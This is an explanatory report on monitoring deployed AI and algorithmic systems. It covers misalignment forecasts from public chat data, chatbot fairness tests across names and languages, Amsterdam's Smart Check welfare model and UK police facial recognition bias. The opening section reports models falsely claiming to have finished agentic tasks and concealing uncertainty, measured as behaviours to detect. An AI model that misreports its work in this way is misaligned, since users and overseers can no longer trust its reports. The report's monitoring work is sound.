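Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from real use.

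In the tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from the public WildChat data were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models misbehaved less in 64% of comparisons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Such forecasts could help an outsider decide what to investigate, but they are too unreliable for judging a single close comparison.

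The method worked much worse for behaviours related to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these as for other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have two or fewer user messages, and few resemble an agent's work. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to detect deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

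Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the grader. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, a testing tool made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that their grader might be biased towards OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order with a different grader, but that grader was also from OpenAI, so the check doesn't rule out this bias.

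### Comparing answers across names, dialects and languages

Chatbots rarely approve or reject anyone, so measures such as flag rates often don't apply to them. A monitor can instead send versions of a request that differ only in a detail suggesting the user's group, and compare the answers. Because answers vary by chance, the monitor has to send each version many times.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this kind on real chats. "First-person" fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone the chatbot is asked to assess. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers took real chats from OpenAI's data and replayed the first message with different names attached. They then used a language model to grade whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, such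 as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John.

Some differences like this arise by chance, so the researchers subtracted cases in which the stereotype ran the other way. If 60 of 10,000 pairs of answers fit a stereotype and 52 reverse it, the net rate is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08%. The study found net rates below 0.1% for gender across ordinary English requests, and no significant difference in the quality of answers. But the average obscured a rate above 2% when users asked an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for a story.

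The grader's ratings closely matched human ratings for gender but less closely for race, so the study's low rates of racial stereotyping are less certain. Swapping names also misses any unfairness that comes from how people write or what they ask about, because the two versions of each request differ only in the name.

Changing the dialect of a prompt can reveal some unfair treatment that changing a name misses. A monitor could send the same question about a rent dispute in standard American English and in African American English, then compare how complete and accurate the advice is. This is harder than changing a name because rewriting a sentence can also change its meaning or tone. Fluent speakers of both dialects should confirm that the two versions ask for the same thing.

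A 2026 comparison of answers in English and Spanish found a larger problem than the name study had. Besides their leading questions, de la Fuente and colleagues asked the six chatbots 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in both languages. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, the figures were 55% and 18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete in English and 82% in Spanish. For Meta's Muse Spark, the shares were 61% and 38%.

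The overall 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since there were 900 answers in each language. The 7-point gap for GPT-5.5 is less certain because it comes from 150 answers in each language and the researchers asked each question only once. They also chose states where voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so accuracy may be higher elsewhere.

A comparison like this needs a grader that works equally well in both languages. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong in each language, and a model grader flags 90% of them. If its false positive rate is 2% in English and 8% in Spanish, it will flag 10.8% of English answers and 16.2% of Spanish ones, a gap of more than 5 points even though the error rates are equal. De la Fuente and colleagues reduced this risk by having people assign the final grades. They also reread the answers whose grades differed most between languages.

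Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying how AI answers differ between individual users, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. They said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy because they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously.

### Testing the version that people use

A company's chatbot app and its *developer interface*, which lets other software send requests to the same model, can give different answers to the same question. The app may add a system prompt, content filters, web search and safeguards for topics such as elections. Researchers often use the developer interface because they can automate thousands of questions, but most voters use the app.

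Reporters found such a difference between consumer apps and developer interfaces during the 2024 US election campaign. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes how they repeated a handful of questions in consumer apps. Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock answers that were not very informative but not inaccurate, whereas their developer interfaces had given inaccurate answers. Anthropic told the reporters that it would add election safeguards to its Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the developer interface later. Testing only the developer interface could therefore have missed protections that voters had.

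A handful of questions can't show how large the difference usually is. But AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, also argues that investigations can't be fully realistic with access to developer interfaces alone.

The test by de la Fuente and colleagues has the same limitation. They used developer interfaces for five of the six chatbots, with web search switched on, and warn that voters may see different answers in the apps. Meta offered no comparable interface, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot, Muse Spark, by hand. Some of the difference between Muse Spark and the others could therefore come from how the questions were entered.

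A company that tests the right product can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic tested its models on more than 600 questions about the midterms and reported that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of them. Searching makes an up-to-date answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, the same model gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of English questions. The two tests used different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that monitored only how often its model searched would not learn how often voters got a usable answer.

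Testing everything by hand in an app is slow, but a tester can run a large test through the developer interface and use a small sample from the app to correct the result. Suppose the interface gives wrong answers to 30% of 2,000 questions. The tester also asks a random 200 of these in the app, using new accounts and recording the date, settings and model version. If the interface got 60 of the 200 wrong and the app got 30 wrong, the app's error rate is about 15%, and the tester has evidence that the app's extra safeguards make a difference.

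## Deciding what to do when monitoring finds a problem

Suppose a hospital's alarm goes off because its sepsis alert now catches 65% of cases in group B, down from 80%. The alarm doesn't show why this happened, and the right response depends on the reason. The hospital could work through the problem in this order:

1. **Confirm the data.** Check for missing outcomes, late diagnoses and changes in how staff record group membership. If one ward's blood results stopped reaching the software, the hospital needs to repair a connection, not a model.
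2. **Locate the cause.** It may lie in the population, the label, the threshold, the model or the way people use the alert.
3. **Limit the harm.** Have a nurse check group B's patients more often, for instance. If the harm could be serious, this should start before anyone knows the cause.
4. **Choose a remedy** that fits the cause.
5. **Recheck every group**, including those that had no problem before.
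6. **Tell the people affected and the regulator**, and correct past decisions where possible.

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update followed a similar order, with a quick fix before the full rollback.

### Finding the cause

A log like the one described earlier lets an analyst test each possible cause separately.

| Possible cause | Check | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Reweight the old results to match today's mix of patients | The reweighted figure falls too |
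| Label | Have reviewers grade a random sample of old and new files by one definition | The decline shrinks or disappears |
| Threshold | Recalculate the figures at the old threshold | Sensitivity recovers |
| Model | Run the previous version on the same inputs | The previous version does better |
| Human use | Compare how quickly staff act on alerts for each group | Actions changed but scores didn't |

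A decline in sensitivity may have more than one cause. Suppose the alert catches 90% of cases in group B patients who arrive with an infection, but only 50% of cases that develop during a stay. When three-quarters of the group's cases were in patients who arrived with an infection, overall sensitivity was 80%. Now only half are, so sensitivity should be 70%. If it is actually 65%, the other 5 points of the decline need another explanation. If recalculating at the old threshold raises sensitivity to 70%, someone probably raised the threshold.

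Restoring the old threshold would therefore recover only a third of the loss. To recover the rest without flagging more people, the hospital needs a model that is better at detecting infections that begin in hospital.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | How many people the system flags | Trades false alarms against missed cases |
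| Recalibrate | The probability attached to each score | One correction for everyone leaves their ranking unchanged |
| Retrain | The ranking itself | Takes longer and can create new gaps |
| Pause | Whether anyone uses the system for now | Gives up any benefit while the pause lasts |
| Withdraw | Whether anyone uses it again | Returns people to an older process with its own errors |

Changing the threshold is quick, and it suits a system that flags too many or too few people overall. Recalibrating helps when someone relies on the probabilities, such as a doctor explaining a risk to a patient. But if a hospital applies one correction to everyone and still flags the top 10% of scores, it will flag the same people, so a gap caused by poor ranking will remain.

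Separate thresholds or corrections for each group can narrow a gap, but they treat people with the same score differently because of their group. That may be unlawful, depending on the country and the trait. A hospital also can't apply them to patients whose group it doesn't know.

Retraining can improve the ranking if the new data contain information the old data lacked. It can also repeat the original mistake, for example if the label was wrong or staff had already acted on the old model's predictions. In the veterans' hospitals described earlier, some gaps kept widening after updates.

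Whether to pause a system depends on what will replace it. Suppose staff using an alert catch 90% of sepsis cases in time in group A and 50% in group B, and without it they would catch 60% and 40%. Pausing the alert would halve the gap, from 40 points to 20, but staff would miss more cases in both groups. The hospital should probably keep the alert on and assign extra staff to check group B. A fraud system that wrongly sends investigators to people's homes is different, because pausing it may spare honest people while costing the agency some money.

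### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, a welfare model, shows how a remedy can pass its tests and then fail in use. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias.

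Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. Gender, nationality and age were not among the 15. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect some groups, the model could learn to flag those groups more often.

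The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. Amsterdam chose the second, which it called the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

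This choice understated the gap among honest applicants because the false positive share, like LinkedIn's formula for false positives, depends on base rates. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones were worth investigating. On the city's measure, non-Dutch people were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, but among applicants with nothing to investigate, they were 1.7 times as likely.

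### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

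To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data include 500 Western applicants, 200 of them investigation worthy, and 500 non-Western applicants, 300 of them investigation worthy. A common version of the method gives these weights:

| | Investigation worthy | Not investigation worthy |
|---|---|---|
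| Western | 200 cases × 1.25 = 250 | 300 cases × 0.83 = 250 |
| Non-Western | 300 cases × 0.83 = 250 | 200 cases × 1.25 = 250 |

After weighting, both groups appear worth investigating at the same rate, so the model is less likely to use facts that only indirectly indicate nationality. Amsterdam's weights changed in the same directions. In the repeat test, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants.

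Other gaps got worse. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew, as one would expect from the incompatibility theorem. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city had corrected only for nationality, and a spokesperson later said its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

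Some people doubted that better weights could solve the problem. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, had asked the city in March 2022 to stop, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave bias against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

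The city went ahead with a live pilot in mid-2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test. The model also increased the number of investigations, and its flags were about as likely to be correct as caseworkers' flags had been.

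Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for the city, instead announced in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Stopping the model was reasonable because it was no more accurate than caseworkers and sent more people to investigators, but the city still needed to correct the bias in its caseworkers' decisions.

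### What a higher threshold could have fixed

Lighthouse Reports argues that the pilot's threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The threshold was probably too low because about half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, so the model gave ordinary applicants scores that were much too high.

Suppose exactly half of the training cases were investigation worthy, compared with 7% of ordinary applications, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. (The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true figure may differ.) In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. To adjust for the lower base rate, multiply by the ordinary odds, 0.07 ÷ 0.93:

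1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so that would have been the chance that an application at the threshold needed investigation, not 56%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications with at least a 56% chance.

A threshold that high would have led to far fewer investigations and probably a higher share of correct flags, but the model would also have missed more problem applications. The excess of investigations was therefore fixable.

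The reversed bias is harder to explain. Raising a threshold changes the size of a gap, and can even change its direction, but there is no particular reason why a low threshold should make a model switch from wrongly flagging more men to wrongly flagging more women. There are at least four other possible explanations:

- **Overcorrection.** The new weights may have pushed too far when the model met ordinary applicants. This fits nationality better than gender, since the city didn't reweight by gender.
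- **Different applicants.** People who applied in mid-2023 may have differed from those in the earlier test.
- **Different judgments.** Investigators decided which flags were wrong, using a label the city knew to be subjective. They may have judged live cases differently from cases in a test without consequences.
- **Chance.** If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of them and 10% of the men, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 5.3 points. If the shares were 24.4% and 20%, it would run from about 0.3 to 8.5 points. The ratio is 1.22 in both cases, but only the second difference is significant.

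The city could test for overcorrection by running the original model on the pilot's applications. If that model also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch applicants, reweighting wasn't the cause. The test would be imperfect because nobody fully investigated most of the applications the pilot model passed.

European privacy law limited the journalists to the totals that the city returned. Those totals cover one trait at a time, so the journalists can't use them to test de Zwart's worry about women with a migration background. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the overall findings matched the city's internal reports.

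The published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, so no direct comparison was possible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers depends on comparing different applicants at different times.

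### A UK police face search that finds the right person

UK police adopted a remedy that narrowed the gap they were worried about, but they reversed it within weeks. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. An officer can submit a *probe image*, such as a still from a security camera. The software compares it with the stored photographs and returns those whose similarity scores exceed a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigating officer look at the results.

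The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the software, which came from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. Researchers searched for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs. In some searches, the database contained a photograph of the volunteer, and the *hit rate* is the share of these searches that returned it. In the others, the volunteer wasn't in the database, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that returned somebody.

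| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive rate: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database, but is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and police chiefs refused to reveal the threshold. A hit rate above 99% is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, so the false positive rate for Black subjects could be 5.5%, 51% or higher. Because the hit rate barely changes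 over this range, it is almost useless for judging the harm.

A wrong result puts someone in the database at risk because they resemble the person in the probe image. Most wrong results come from the same demographic group as the probe, so the harm also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the demographic breakdown of top-ranked wrong results at a threshold of 0.7, using the mix of people whom police arrest. Black women would account for 9% of these results, although they make up only 1% of the arrests in the estimate. White men would account for 29% of the results and make up 69% of the arrests.

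These rates may not match those in real searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while security camera pictures often aren't, so the real hit rate is probably lower. The real database is also about a hundred times larger and contains many more lookalikes, which tends to raise the false positive rate at a given threshold.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

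The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how much useful information police lost, because the figures include wrong matches as well as right ones. Two invented examples, each with 1,000 searches, fit these figures equally well.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1: right person returned | 130 | 120 |
| Example 1: only wrong people returned | 430 | 20 |
| Example 2: right person returned | 400 | 130 |
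| Example 2: only wrong people returned | 160 | 10 |

In the first example, police lose 10 useful leads and avoid 410 misleading ones, so the higher threshold is clearly better. In the second, they lose 270 useful leads and have a serious reason to object. Police could find out which example is closer to the truth by rerunning a few hundred searches from solved cases at both settings, and they could also test settings in between. In the laboratory, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the hit rate by 1.6 points and removed over 90% of the false positives.

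A higher threshold can also create a different gap. At 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but its hit rate was 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. Missing a suspect doesn't harm that suspect, though it may harm victims, and a police force could reasonably consider this gap less serious than one in false positives. The force should still measure both gaps before it chooses a threshold.

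### Human review and the 2026 inspection

The Home Office's main defence was that the software makes no decisions. Officers must compare the faces themselves, treat a match as a lead instead of evidence, and look for other evidence before acting. This protects people if officers do it well, since a wrong result leads to no arrest if the operator rejects it. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

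Human review reduces errors but does not necessarily narrow the relative gap between groups. If officers rejected 90% of wrong results in every group, the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.80 would fall to 0.004% for white subjects and 0.55% for Black subjects, which is still more than 100 times as high. To remove the gap, officers would have to be much better at rejecting wrong results for the groups that get more of them.

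In December 2025, the Home Office announced that it had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators didn't know that matches were only leads. Some didn't look for enough other evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces.

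These findings considerably weaken the Home Office's defence. They don't show how many people police wrongly pursued because of the software's bias, which was one of the questions ministers had set. That number may be impossible to work out because police didn't always log their searches. Poor records also make the earlier lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. If searches were counted the same way as in the earlier figures, police were getting possible matches even more often than before they briefly raised the threshold.

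The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias late. The Home Office had the first findings in March 2024, and its ministers heard about them that October, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it had found out only the week before, about 20 months after the first findings. It called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

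### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought new software from another company, Idemia, for a national face-matching service. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the software can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between demographic groups, and commits the department to monitoring it in use. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. In November 2026, inspectors still described bias in the algorithm they had examined.

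"No significant difference" is a weaker assurance than it may seem. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software's false positive rates also didn't differ significantly, yet the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. The test had too few volunteers to rule out chance. The Home Office could give a stronger assurance by publishing each group's rate, with confidence intervals, at the setting police will use.

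The Home Office could also have considered updating the software rather than replacing it. Cognitec released the old version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A newer version might have reduced the bias sooner, though the Home Office would have had to test it first.

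### Essex police pause their cameras

Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a *watchlist* of people the police want to find. Essex police commissioned University of Cambridge academics to test their system, using 188 actors who walked past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the cameras identified about half of those on the watchlist. The cameras were more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black people than others.

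The system wrongly identified only six people. Four of them were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If race made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. That is some evidence of bias, but one different result would have made it much weaker. The difference in correct identifications is better supported, though its ethical meaning is less obvious. The police want to find everyone on the watchlist, but if the cameras miss more white people, being on the list has worse consequences for Black people.

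A National Physical Laboratory test of the same technology also found the highest hit rate for Black men, but the difference wasn't significant. At a threshold of 0.90, the old software for searching custody photographs had its lowest hit rate for Black men. A force therefore can't assume that one system's bias will resemble another's.

Essex police paused their deployments, reviewed the results with the software's supplier and sought a further academic assessment. In March 2026, the force said it had revised its policies and procedures and was confident that it could resume. Pausing was a sensible response to uncertain evidence, because it limited any harm while the force investigated. The public case for resuming is weaker, because the force's statement gave no new figures for each group. The obvious check is to repeat the walk past the cameras with the updated system and settings, ideally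 with more people.

Other police forces face similar problems. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the choice of people on a watchlist. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the regulator later made 107 recommendations to five forces it had audited, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

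### Who must monitor and report

The EU AI Act divides these duties between *providers*, who develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it. Amsterdam would have been both the provider and the deployer of Smart Check.

| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployers | Follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months |
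| 72 | Providers | Plan for and collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

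Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count even if nobody is physically hurt. But an alarm about a fairness gap doesn't prove a breach, so a provider could spend months investigating before it accepted that the reporting deadline applied. The monitoring duties also exclude sensitive operational data held by police, which could leave the maker of a face search tool with little information about how it performs.

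Article 26 takes effect on the same dates as the Act's logging rule, in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, so they have no practical effect until then either.

The Act doesn't apply to UK police. British public bodies have a general duty to consider equality, but the inspectors found no comprehensive law on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, announced plans for new legislation and an independent watchdog.

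In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. Hospitals must report these deaths and serious injuries too. These rules apply to AI software only if it counts as a medical device.

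Injury reports are a poor way to find a fairness gap. When an alert misses a patient with sepsis, staff see a patient who became very ill and may have no reason to suspect the software. Only a comparison across many patients would show that the software misses one group more often. The FDA can require such studies for particular devices, but it has mostly relied on recommendations. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency advised companies to describe how they would monitor an AI device's performance, and in September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure that performance.

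The FDA also lets companies seek advance approval for planned updates and the tests each update must pass. This makes retraining faster, so it matters whether those tests include results for every group.

### What outsiders need to check an operator's account

Public statements about a system can be out of date or too vague to test. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in a government register of algorithms, lists the model as out of use. Yet it still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. The entry does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

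A journalist, regulator or researcher who wants to check an operator's account should ask for:

- **Counts for each group**, including true and false positives and negatives. A statement that women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged doesn't show how many women that was, or whether chance could explain it.
- **The threshold, and every change to it.** Without the police setting, nobody outside can tell which row of the laboratory's results applies.
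- **How people decided which flags were correct**, and how many unflagged cases they checked.
- **The same figures for the process the system replaced.** Amsterdam collected these, which is how it knew that its caseworkers were biased too.
- **New results after any remedy**, from the version and setting now in use.
- **Dates** showing when the operator learned of a problem and whom it told.

Outsiders also need a way to run their own tests. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes Lighthouse Reports' remote testing arrangement with Amsterdam as the first of its kind, to the organization's knowledge. The method could work for many public bodies that can't release personal records. To reduce the need for trust, an independent auditor could watch the tests run and compare a random sample of the records with the original case files.
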